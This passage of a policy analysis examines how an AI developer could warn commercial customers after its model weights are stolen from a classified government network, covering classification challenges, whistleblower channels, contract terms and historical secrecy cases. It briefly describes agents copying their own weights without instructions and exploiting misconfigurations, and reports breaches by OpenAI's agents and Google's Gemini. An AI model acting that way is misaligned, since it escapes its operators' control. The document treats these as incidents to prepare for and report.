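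The court accepted that Twitter had a First Amendment interest in publishing the figures but found that the restriction met strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Judges had read classified evidence that exact numbers would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching, and Twitter could still publish the figures in permitted ranges. Twitter's lawyers were not entitled to see the classified evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

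The developer could argue that its case differs from Twitter's in two ways. Surveillance statutes imposed secrecy on Twitter and gave recipients of national security letters a quick way to get a judge's review, but no such statute covers the theft of a company's weights. Twitter could also publish a range, while the developer can say nothing about the theft, so a court might ask whether the agency could allow some general statement. However, the developer works under a security agreement that Twitter never signed, and it would face secret evidence, as Twitter did. The better-known Pentagon Papers ruling of 1971, which let newspapers publish a leaked history of the Vietnam War, protects the developer even less because the newspapers had made no promise of secrecy.

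A lawsuit would also prevent the panel from hearing an appeal about the same facts. The developer should sue only if it wants to settle a principle, or if the agency claims control over something the developer could have found on its own.

British courts also expect people to seek authorisation before disclosing classified information. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords refused a public-interest defence to David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges said he could have sought official authorisation and asked a court to review a refusal. A developer with a British defence contract could seek the same review if it were refused permission to disclose an incident.

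### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing inside a government agency. The Defense Department's inspector general can take complaints through classified channels, including from contractors' staff. The office can't declassify anything, but its inquiries may lead an agency to reconsider. It is the right place to complain if a cleared engineer believes that officials hid the theft to protect themselves, but it is less useful if she only thinks they weighed the risks badly.

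The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 offers a faster route to the congressional intelligence committees. It covers employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors, including those of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, who have an "urgent concern". An urgent concern is a serious problem or violation in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. Differences of opinion about policy do not qualify. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the complaint is not sent, the employee can contact the committees directly after telling the agency head and following instructions on handling the classified information.

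If the defence agency in the example case is not part of the intelligence community, its contractor's staff would probably fall outside this act. They could still write to the armed services committees. The SF-312 preserves existing legal rights to communicate with Congress, but those rights do not permit every disclosure of classified information. An employee should get advice from a cleared lawyer and arrange a secure meeting, because members of Congress need no clearance but their staff do.

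Both intelligence committees have procedures for publishing classified information over the executive's objection, but they rarely use them. In January 2018 the House committee voted to release a memo by its Republican majority about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The president had five days to object, but because he wanted the memo published, he declassified it four days after the vote.

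A committee can also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to assess whether a classification is proper, a role described in the *PIDB CY2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The board only makes recommendations to the president and works mainly on historical records, so it is unlikely to speed up a warning. A classified briefing to a senator who can call the head of the agency would probably do more in the first weeks.

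### Protection for employees who report

None of these protections covers an employee who discloses classified facts to customers or a journalist. Protection for reports to authorised recipients depends on the customer.

| Employee works for | Protection from retaliation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor of an ordinary defence agency | Section 4701 of title 10 covers reports to Congress, an inspector general or certain company managers. The employee can eventually sue. | The report must concern specified wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. |
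| A contractor of an intelligence agency | A 2018 law forbids reprisals, including through the employee's clearance. | Enforcement runs through inspectors general and the executive branch, with no ordinary right to sue. |

Section 4701 excludes disclosures by intelligence contractors' staff that relate to intelligence activities or that they discovered in that work. An engineer who serves both intelligence agencies and other customers may not know which rule applies until she has lost her job. Courts are also reluctant to help if the reprisal is the loss of a clearance, which an engineer needs to work on the contract. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

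The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap, but it does not appear to have become law. It would protect employees who lawfully report security failures that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology, and let them sue if the Labor Department did not act in time. It would not authorise anyone to disclose classified information.

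California's frontier AI law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. An engineer who maintains serving software may not be covered, and she could not send classified facts to the state even if she were. The EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026, but those rules leave national protections for classified information in place.

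### The routes against the calendar

Customers most need the reason for a warning while they are deciding whether to act on it. The table assumes that the developer asks for release on 6 January 2027, sends its notice on 8 January with a 48-hour deadline, files a formal challenge on 11 January, and moves the last customer to a new model version by 31 March.

| Date | Step | What a release could still do for customers |
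|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2027 | Informal request to the classifying official | Speed up the update and explain the advice on safeguards |
| 10 January | The customers' 48-hour deadline passes | Persuade customers that have not updated, and explain the advice on safeguards |
| About 1 February | A credible "urgent concern" sent on 11 January reaches the intelligence committees, if the act applies | Help those still using the stolen version |
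| 12 March | The agency's first reply to the challenge is due | Help the last few customers to move |
| 11 May | The developer can go to the appeals panel if the agency has not replied | Explain past events |
| 10 July | The right to appeal over that missed deadline expires | The same |
| 9 August | The agency's file is due, if the developer appealed on 11 May and the panel's staff took their full 30 days to request it | The same |
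| 11 January 2028 | The first answer is due, had the developer filed for declassification review instead | The same |

Only the informal request is quick enough to meet the first deadline. If the first person the security officer asks can't decide, she should take the request to the agency's senior classification official the same day. She should also prepare the formal challenge without waiting for a written refusal.

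The timing is worse for the developer if the agency has not yet decided whether the flaw is classified. If the developer submitted its engineers' report on 6 January, the agency has 30 days, until 5 February, to decide, and before then there may be no decision to challenge formally. In the meantime, the developer can only tell customers to install version 4.2 or, if a customer faces an imminent threat to life, rely on an emergency release.

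## Agreeing disclosure terms before deployment

After a theft, the developer depends on busy officials to decide quickly what it may disclose. It can reduce this dependence by agreeing disclosure terms before it hands over the weights, while the agency still wants something that only the developer can supply. Once the weights are in the Secret region, the agency can run the model without the developer's help, and the developer can only threaten to withhold updates.

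Government policy makes this loss of leverage nearly permanent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.

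The developer's bargaining power is limited even before installation. Eight companies have agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, so an agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can try another. Anthropic, which lost its place after a contract dispute, is still challenging in court the department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The dispute was not about disclosure, but it may discourage other companies from asking for unusual clauses.

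Companies have had more success when many of them objected at once. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed contract terms for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), they included an irrevocable licence for any lawful government use. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the draft also banned AI components made by foreign companies. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA dropped the ban, protected contractors' existing intellectual property and narrowed the range of purchases the terms cover. A defence agency buying for a secret network may be less flexible, but the Pentagon's suppliers could still all propose the same disclosure terms.

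A developer that has already installed its model gets another chance to negotiate disclosure terms whenever the agency wants a newer version or the contract comes up for renewal.

### Terms worth seeking

The developer needs each term signed by an official with authority over it. A contracting officer can agree to a deadline but usually can't decide what is classified, so an original classification authority has to approve any term that lists a fact as unclassified. A developer working under the cloud provider's contract has to get both signatures through the provider.

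Contract terms cannot prevent an official from later classifying a fact that meets the order's conditions, and they would not protect an employee who then disclosed it. They can only settle some questions in advance and require the agency to answer the others quickly. The sample wording below is invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt it.

#### A guide that lists the developer's own facts

The security classification guide should list which facts about the developer's business are unclassified, so that cleared staff don't have to judge them under a vague entry about system weaknesses.

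> The names, versions and weights of models that the Developer sells commercially, the source code of its commercial software, and any defect in that software are unclassified when they appear without reference to the Agency, the System or any event on the System. This includes defects that the Developer's cleared staff find after receiving classified information.

The last phrase would settle the main dispute in the example case. It is also the phrase an agency is most likely to refuse, because the agency can't foresee every defect. Some flaws may be so obscure that announcing one would reveal to the thieves that somebody had watched them use it. Even without that phrase, the entry would stop an official from treating the standard weights as classified.

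#### A presumption of release for shared software

When the developer supplies the same software to the agency and to customers outside the government, a presumption of release would let the developer warn those customers about a flaw unless the agency objected in time.

> The Developer may describe a defect in shared software to its customers, and release a correction, unless the Release Official objects. The Agency may delay release once, for up to 72 hours, if an official with classification authority describes in writing the damage that release would cause. When the delay ends, the Developer may send the short notice in Annex A.

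Without a 72-hour limit, the agency could take 30 days to decide whether the engineers' report is classified. The agency might refuse the limit to avoid alerting the thieves, or to keep the flaw for its own use. If it will not accept 72 hours, a one-week limit would still be much better than none.

#### A notice that the agency has already approved

The agency can approve a customer notice before there is anything to report, with blanks for the version number, the deadline and the technical details. Annex A would hold a full notice that describes the flaw and a short one that gives only the version to install, the deadline and the instructions.

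> The Agency approves the release of the notices in Annex A to any customer at any time. The Developer may fill in the blanks without further approval, but must first show the Release Official any detail that comes from the Agency or its records.

Agreeing the text of a notice before deployment should spare the developer the ten-business-day application that many defence contracts require, since the contracting officer would already have approved the text in writing. An agency could object that it cannot judge a notice without knowing the circumstances, because the date alone might reveal something. The developer can weaken that objection by sending the same notices about ordinary bugs, so that customers receive several a year.

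#### An answer within hours, from a named official

> The Agency will name a Release Official and a deputy, each with written authority to decide whether a text is classified and to approve its release. One of them will be available by secure telephone at all times. Within 24 hours of receiving a text, the official will approve it, strike out particular words, or refuse it with reasons. If the official does not reply by then, the Developer may release whatever the Guide lists as unclassified.

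The official should be able to strike out words, because someone who has a day to decide and can only approve or refuse will often refuse as a precaution. The provision on silence matters even more, because otherwise an agency could miss the deadline without consequence.

The government already expects similar speed from companies. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, that would give many companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. An agency can probably read a one-page notice within 24 hours.

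The contracting agency can reasonably object that the secret may belong to an intelligence agency that has not signed the contract. Its official could then promise only to forward the developer's disclosure request within the hour. Agencies may also refuse to treat silence as permission to disclose. If so, the developer should ask that unanswered requests go automatically to the agency's senior classification official.

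#### Cleared directors and lawyers

> The Agency accepts that one non-executive director, one company lawyer and the head of commercial security each need to know about any compromise of the Developer's model. Before installing the model, the Agency will support their clearance applications.

This ensures that the theft is not known only to people who might be to blame for it, and that somebody can track the reporting deadlines. Listing posts rather than names spares the developer from renegotiating when somebody leaves, though each successor will need a clearance. The agency may object that three more people could leak the secret, and that the director has a duty to shareholders. It could give the three only a summary that omits the source and the suspected actor.

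#### Withdrawing the model without giving reasons

If a developer has to explain why it is withdrawing a model and the explanation is classified, it may be unable to withdraw the model lawfully. But an agency probably cannot let a supplier withdraw a model from a classified network at will, because the memorandum requires it to prevent that. The developer could instead ask for the right to stop supplying new versions, or not to renew, without explanation. Neither right would have limited the damage in the example case, because the thieves already had a copy of the model.

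The 40 commercial customers can agree to a stronger clause:

> The Developer may replace or withdraw any model version on 48 hours' notice and need not give a reason. It will offer a replacement or refund the unused part of the fee.

The clause would let the developer move its customers off the stolen version quickly without inventing an excuse. A hospital that has to test each version before using it may reject a 48-hour period, and could negotiate a longer one for withdrawals unrelated to security. Every contract should contain the clause, and the developer should also use it for routine changes, because otherwise its first use would suggest that the developer was hiding something.

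### The practices of 16 October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives developers official guidance from NIST (the government's standards agency), NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves.

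The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. It would be a control incident if an agent in the Secret region copied its own weights to another system without instructions, but not if people stole the weights through a software flaw.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend these preparations, among others:

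- Give agents only the access they need, and assume that they will often find and exploit misconfigurations.
- Identify and restrict the channels through which somebody could copy the weights or run the model unmonitored.
- Decide in advance how to recognise an incident and score its severity.
- Run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.
- Create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents.

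The channel for outside reports would be especially useful to a developer that works with classified systems. If a customer reported that an unknown website was offering a model that answers exactly like the developer's, the commercial security team would have non-government evidence of a stolen copy. The team could investigate it without relying on anything the cleared staff know.

The reporting stage assumes that the company is free to talk. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, companies should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. They should also pass on lessons to model developers and to the companies that provide tests and infrastructure. After meeting their legal reporting duties, they can volunteer further details to NIST and the NSA. The last practice, according to The Vanguard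 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. In the example case, the thieves compromised the systems of the agency and the cloud provider, so a developer that followed this advice closely might still not tell the 40 customers.

The practices do not appear to address classified incidents. The definitions and preparation practices do not mention classified information, and neither summary of the reporting stage describes an exception for it. The gap is surprising because NSA (2026) called the guidance "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems, which include classified networks. The phrase "where appropriate" allows for secrecy but does not specify whom a developer should ask or how long to wait.

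The National Law Review summary predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and advises companies to check that their contracts are consistent with them. If customers start asking for incident timelines, the developer should promise to provide them "except where the law forbids disclosure", and include those words in every contract from the start.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering new guidance on attacks against AI systems, which would fit a theft of model weights better than the October practices do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users among the topics for future work. Developers could ask NIST to cover classified deployments in that work.

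### Memorandum 11 and the defence authorization acts

The published text of the White House memorandum sets no terms on what an AI vendor must report or may disclose. It defines "AI incident response", including the response to data loss and hostile attacks, but never uses the phrase again. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, both due in early September, and either could contain such terms. A developer should ask the agency whether the annex affects its contract. The developer could not enforce even a helpful provision, because the memorandum states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

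The Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies were to set up partnerships with willing companies by early October to protect advanced AI. These may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff, which could make clearances easier to get. The developer could propose its disclosure terms as part of such a partnership.

Congress's annual defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, but does not appear to settle what a vendor may disclose after an incident. The 2027 act was still under discussion in October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to add safeguards to it.

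A separate Senate bill, introduced on 29 September by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, goes further on reporting (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, or that use a model from such a company. They would have to report known or suspected theft of their models, and would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

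The bill would send information to the government, and the article mentions no provision that would help a company warn its customers. The bill could still help customers indirectly. If the developer in the example case reported the theft on 7 January, the committees would know by 14 January, and a senator could press the agency to release the facts that customers need.

GSA's final AI contracting clause, in force since 19 October, requires contractors to notify the government of incidents and model changes, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The Pentagon's new standard wording for AI contracts covers political neutrality and accuracy, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Pentagon offices may tailor that wording to each purchase, which suggests that they could also add clauses on disclosure.

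### Rehearsing an instruction without reasons

Even with good terms, the developer's uncleared staff will have to do most of the work without knowing the reason for it. They should practise this. CISA has run a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency, for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. One of its main aims was to find ways of sharing information, according to SecurityWeek. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, also promotes tabletop exercises for AI failures. The developer can adapt these formats to test what happens when colleagues are not allowed to share information:

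1. Somebody with no access to the classified contract writes the scenario, so that it cannot hint at a real weakness.
2. The facility security officer gives the head of engineering a single page. It tells him to release a waiting update within 24 hours, send the short notice to every customer and not discuss the reasons.
3. Uncleared engineers, support staff and press officers carry out the instruction on test systems. Volunteers play customers and a reporter, and press them for an explanation.
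4. Observers record when each step was finished, where work stopped, and any explanation that staff made up.
5. Afterwards, everyone who took part writes down what they think the secret was.

If most participants guess "a theft from a government system", the instruction or their colleagues' behaviour gave it away. The exercise may also reveal practical obstacles, such as a release system that rejects any change without a written reason, or a manager who will not act until an uncleared executive has heard the full story.

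Training people to obey unexplained orders is a serious risk, because an intruder impersonating the security officer could exploit the habit, and so could an executive who wanted to hide a mistake. The developer should limit such orders to a short list of protective steps: installing a tested update, replacing keys, disconnecting a server and sending an approved notice. Two cleared people should confirm each order in person, and the cleared director should review it afterwards.

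### The example case with and without the terms

The dates below are illustrative. Each row assumes that the cleared engineers find the flaw on Wednesday 6 January 2027, that the fix is ready when the agency answers, and that no official classifies the fix itself.

| Scenario | Day on which customers are warned | Days after the engineers find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Terms agreed, and the agency approves the full notice | 7 January | 1 |
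| No terms, but the agency is helpful | 8 January | 2 |
| Terms agreed, but the agency uses its 72-hour delay | 10 January, with the short notice | 4 |
| No terms, and the agency takes 30 days to decide that the flaw is unclassified | 5 February | 30 |
| The same, but the developer asks for the contracting officer's approval only after that decision | 22 February | 47 |

The terms are worth negotiating because the developer can't know beforehand whether the agency will be helpful. They save only one day if it is, but without them a slow agency could leave the ten customers that run their own software exposed for a month or more. In every row, with or without the terms, customers learn about the flaw but not the stolen weights.

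The terms also can't make the developer itself act faster. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, says that OpenAI told Australia about a breach by its agents 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. A developer that slow would gain almost nothing from an official who answers within 24 hours.

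## Whether secrecy or disclosure does less harm

A contract can make officials answer quickly, but they still have to decide whether releasing a fact would do more harm than withholding it. Advocates of secrecy and advocates of disclosure each make four main claims. Most of these claims are true of only some facts about a theft, and several are true only for the first few days.

### The case for secrecy

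Thieves who see an announcement learn that they have been detected. Until then, they may keep using the same accounts and servers, and investigators can watch them, find out whom they work for and look for other systems they have entered. But the agency can't leave the vulnerable software running for long, and once it shuts the software down, any thief who tries to return will notice. This argument for secrecy is therefore strong while investigators are watching and much weaker afterwards.

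The danger to a source can last far longer. If only five people in a foreign service knew about the theft, a public report of it would give that service five suspects, even if it didn't explain how the agency had found out. In the example case, the agency also has access logs, so thieves who read the report might assume that the agency had found out from the logs. But if they had erased their traces, they would know that the logs showed nothing and would start looking for an informer.

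Publicity can also draw other attackers to a flaw that some operators haven't fixed, as many hadn't when criminals used EternalBlue. The usual remedy is to warn operators privately and publish the details later. Keeping the flaw secret from the operators as well protects them only if no other attacker finds it, and AI models that search for flaws have made it more likely that one will.

The remaining claim is that news of the theft would change what people do with the copy. Thieves who learned that the developer was about to retire the stolen version might hurry to use it against the 40 customers. Disclosure adds little to that danger, because the thieves will see the customers moving to a new version anyway. A greater worry is that other governments or criminals might learn that a copy exists and try to buy or steal it. But a state that stole the model for its own use would guard the file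 closely and would probably be harder to rob than the agency was.

### The case for disclosure

Disclosing the theft could help other developers, because the developer's notice goes only to its own customers. If other developers manage memory in a similar way, their software may have a similar flaw, and they would look for it sooner if they knew that it had already led to the theft of a model. Disclosure matters less to customers who run the same software, since they mostly need the fix, and the notice gives them that without mentioning a theft.

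Defenders outside government may also understand an attack better than the officials handling it. Arnold and Llerena wrote that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors. An agency could give some experts clearances, but it would have to know in advance who will have something useful to say, and it is unlikely to pick an online sceptic. Arnold and Llerena accept that publication can help attackers and expose a company's intellectual property. The Hugging Face case also shows that outsiders can help with incomplete information, since OpenAI had not yet explained how strong its test environment was or what instructions it had given the agents.

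Another claim is that hidden failures recur because people can't learn from a mistake they haven't heard about. The best objection is that a regulator can force a company to fix a problem without telling the public. But the same failure could still recur at companies the regulator doesn't supervise or doesn't think to check.

An official may be deciding whether to classify evidence of their own agency's mistake, such as a missed update. But the same file often contains both embarrassing and sensitive facts, so a motive for concealment doesn't prove that the secrecy is unjustified.

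### What advocates of sharing would keep private

Most proposals for AI companies to share more about incidents would send reports to a government agency or to other companies, and few of their supporters want everything published. These proposals therefore conflict with official secrecy less than full publication would.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a leading AI system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the AI system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of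 discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

Ortega's definition of an incident is much broader than the one in the state laws, and would arguably cover the theft in the example case. If the developer had argued that its model was safe because it refuses dangerous requests, the theft would weaken that argument, since the thieves can train the refusals out. But Ortega's proposal covers publicly released systems, so the developer could reply that it doesn't cover the system where the theft happened. Ortega also admits that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each document before release.

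The agency's power to order improvements would be especially useful after a classified theft. For example, the agency could tell every developer to change how its serving software handles memory without revealing that anyone had exploited a flaw there. Ortega does not appear to discuss this use. Companies would have to obey an order they couldn't properly question, so somebody outside the agency would need to check afterwards whether it was justified.

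In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asks what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts in other countries. She would share definitions of an incident and testing standards by default, and decide case by case about most test results. She puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in her most sensitive group, because a leak could reveal the companies' weaknesses and help someone steal their models. The institutes could still share less detailed versions or tell a few trusted allies. She accepts that a report could help other countries prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, but thinks the international network of institutes is the wrong place to share it at present. She would therefore keep the details from the network even if the model was stolen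 from an ordinary commercial server and the theft was unclassified.

In March 2025, the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, but outsiders have only the Forum's own account of how useful this has been. A commenter on an AI safety forum, in a thread headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

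The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle, four of the eight companies that agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, were therefore outside the Forum's agreement. Stolen weights fall naturally under the agreement's category of attempted break-ins. But a private agreement can't release anyone from the SF-312, so a member's cleared staff could tell another member about a classified theft only with the government's permission.

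None of these three schemes appears to explain what should happen when the government has classified an incident. Gekker and colleagues come closer, because they want the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and to adapt its staff vetting for people who work with sensitive AI. Officials could then warn a cleared person at each developer. They would still choose whether to do so, and the proposal doesn't settle how long they may wait.

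### Three past secrets

#### The B-29 accident report

On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six military personnel and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The lower courts told the government to hand over the report or lose the case, according to Fisher's *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings without any judge having read the report. It relied largely on an affidavit from the Air Force secretary and the service's chief lawyer. According to a later petition from the families, described in Inside the Air Force (2003), the widows then settled for $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded.

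The Air Force declassified the papers in 2000. They ran to more than 250 pages and attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003). The families asked the courts to reopen the case, alleging in a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the Air Force had lied.

In 2005, a federal appeals court refused to find fraud on the court in the original state secrets case. In an opinion by Judge Aldisert, the judges found an "obviously reasonable" truthful reading of the Air Force's statements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005). On that reading, the Air Force had been worried about revealing how the bomber worked, and had not claimed that every page held a secret. Government lawyers had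 also argued that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago, the Reporters Committee reported.

The case is therefore weaker evidence of a lie than the families believed, but it shows the danger of accepting an agency's description of a file that no outsider has read. A judge who had read the report in 1953 might have been able to give the widows the pages on maintenance and withhold anything sensitive about the aircraft. Similarly, the agency in the example case could be protecting a source and hiding a missed update in the same file, and only an independent reader could separate the two.

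#### The uranium spill in Tennessee

On 6 March 2006, about nine gallons of a uranium solution leaked at the plant of Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the US Navy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* warned that the leak could have started a nuclear chain reaction, depending on how much uranium the liquid contained. Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which summarised a New York Times article, reported that the spill kept the plant closed for seven months and was one of only three incidents that year serious enough for the regulator's annual report to Congress.

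The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the spill from the public without classifying it. Since August 2004 it had marked most information about this plant and one in Virginia "official use only", fearing after the 2001 terrorist attacks that public documents could help an attacker. After the spill it changed the plant's licence and gave the public 20 days to ask for a hearing, but it put the same marking on the document announcing this, so the public could not have known to ask.

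The story came out in 2007 because the Commission mentioned the spill briefly in its report to Congress. CBS News reported that the policy had covered more than 1,740 documents from the Commission's public archive, as well as papers about the policy itself. That July, the Commission announced in *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007) that it had published the order, which identified no current security issues. The commissioners overturned the policy on 31 August, according to the Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007). The Commission later posted 58 event reports it had withheld, after removing some sensitive details, mainly building identifiers.

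This case offers evidence for both secrecy and disclosure. The regulator knew about the spill and required changes, so the problem was addressed even though it was hidden from the public. But the later redactions suggest that the Commission could have protected the plant by removing a few details from each document. Instead, it applied one label to almost everything, so people living nearby lost their chance of a hearing. An agency that classifies an entire incident instead of considering each fact makes a similar mistake.

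#### Britain's hidden data leak

In early 2022 somebody working for the British government mistakenly released a file with details of more than 33,000 people who had applied to move to Britain from Afghanistan, most of them because they had worked with the British. The Ministry of Defence found out in August 2023, after somebody posted part of it on Facebook. Two media companies that already knew agreed not to publish, according to the High Court's *MOD v Persons Unknown* (2025). The ministry still went to court in case other journalists found out. On 1 September a judge, Robin Knowles, went beyond its request and issued a super-injunction, which forbade anyone to disclose the leak or the existence of the injunction. The ministry expected to need about four months to protect the people in the file, but the order lasted nearly two years.

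The case for secrecy was that the Taliban probably did not know about the leak, that news of it would make them look for the file, and that they might kill thousands of the people named in it. Martin Chamberlain, the judge who took over the case, accepted this in November 2023, but warned that ministers were making decisions in a "scrutiny vacuum" because Parliament and the press could not discuss them.

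By the following spring the government planned to offer relocation to about 20,000 people, including relatives, and nothing but an eventual notification to about 80,000 others. Chamberlain required an official to answer questions from the journalists' lawyer and, in a closed hearing, from security-cleared lawyers acting in the journalists' interests. In May 2024 he decided to end the injunction. Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, published once the secrecy was over, gave these reasons:

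- **The Taliban might already know.** The Facebook post had stayed up for four days in a group of some 1,300 members, and a warning sent to five applicants in Afghanistan had probably reached at least 65 families. If the Taliban had the file, secrecy was stopping people from hiding. If they knew about the file but couldn't get it, secrecy achieved nothing.
- **The secret would not last.** The Taliban would probably get the file within months or a few years. The 80,000 would then be in danger without having had any warning.
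- **Unlikely harms still count.** The ministry thought it improbable that the Taliban knew. But it had itself relied on a 25–35% chance of harm when it argued for keeping the injunction's existence secret.
- **Ministers were spending billions of pounds without public debate.** Chamberlain thought this objectionable in principle, and likely to produce worse decisions.

Chamberlain gave the ministry 21 days to notify people before the injunction ended. The ministry appealed, and Vos, Singh and Warby (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, restored it. They held that Chamberlain had not properly considered the effects of lifting it. The announcement would turn a "real possibility" that the Taliban had the file into a "virtual certainty". Chamberlain hoped political pressure would help the 80,000, but that pressure could begin only after the announcement, when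 it would be too late.

In 2025 Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had taken no part in the original decisions, reviewed the policy for the government. He concluded that the file was unlikely to make much difference to the danger people faced, because the Taliban already had so much other information. Chamberlain decided that this fundamentally undermined the evidence for secrecy, and the injunction ended on 15 July 2025. In his High Court judgment, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), he left it to others to consider whether judges give such official assessments too much weight. By then the government had relocated almost 7,000 Afghans because of the leak, at a cost of about £850 million, according to ministry figures in Press Gazette.

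The review suggests that the ministry should have commissioned an independent review much earlier than 2025. It does not prove that the first injunction was wrong, because in 2023 the judges had a warning of mass killing and no evidence against it.

The appeal judges' argument is weaker for stolen weights than it was for the Afghan file. The thieves already have the model, so announcing the theft does not help them get it. The argument is stronger for the flaw, because any attacker could learn of it from a public description while some customers were still unprotected. But those customers can install an update within a day or two, whereas a family in Kabul might have had nowhere to go. That favours telling customers soon, before the public.

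The case also shows that trusted outsiders can keep a secret. Several news organisations knew about the leak, and none reported it while the injunction was in force. The ministry had to keep justifying the secrecy to a judge because it needed his order to restrain the press. An American agency that classifies a theft does not have to go to court, since the developer's cleared staff have already agreed to keep classified information secret.

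### Evidence from current AI secrecy

In August Congress began asking why the federal centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press. The explanation may be ordinary. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that the government is hiding more. Whatever the reason, if somebody stole a model released this autumn, the developer's customers could not consult a public federal assessment of what it can do.

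Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael to lead the Super Intelligence Force showed that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy. The appointments don't prove this, since the same officials also demanded that companies tell the public about incidents.

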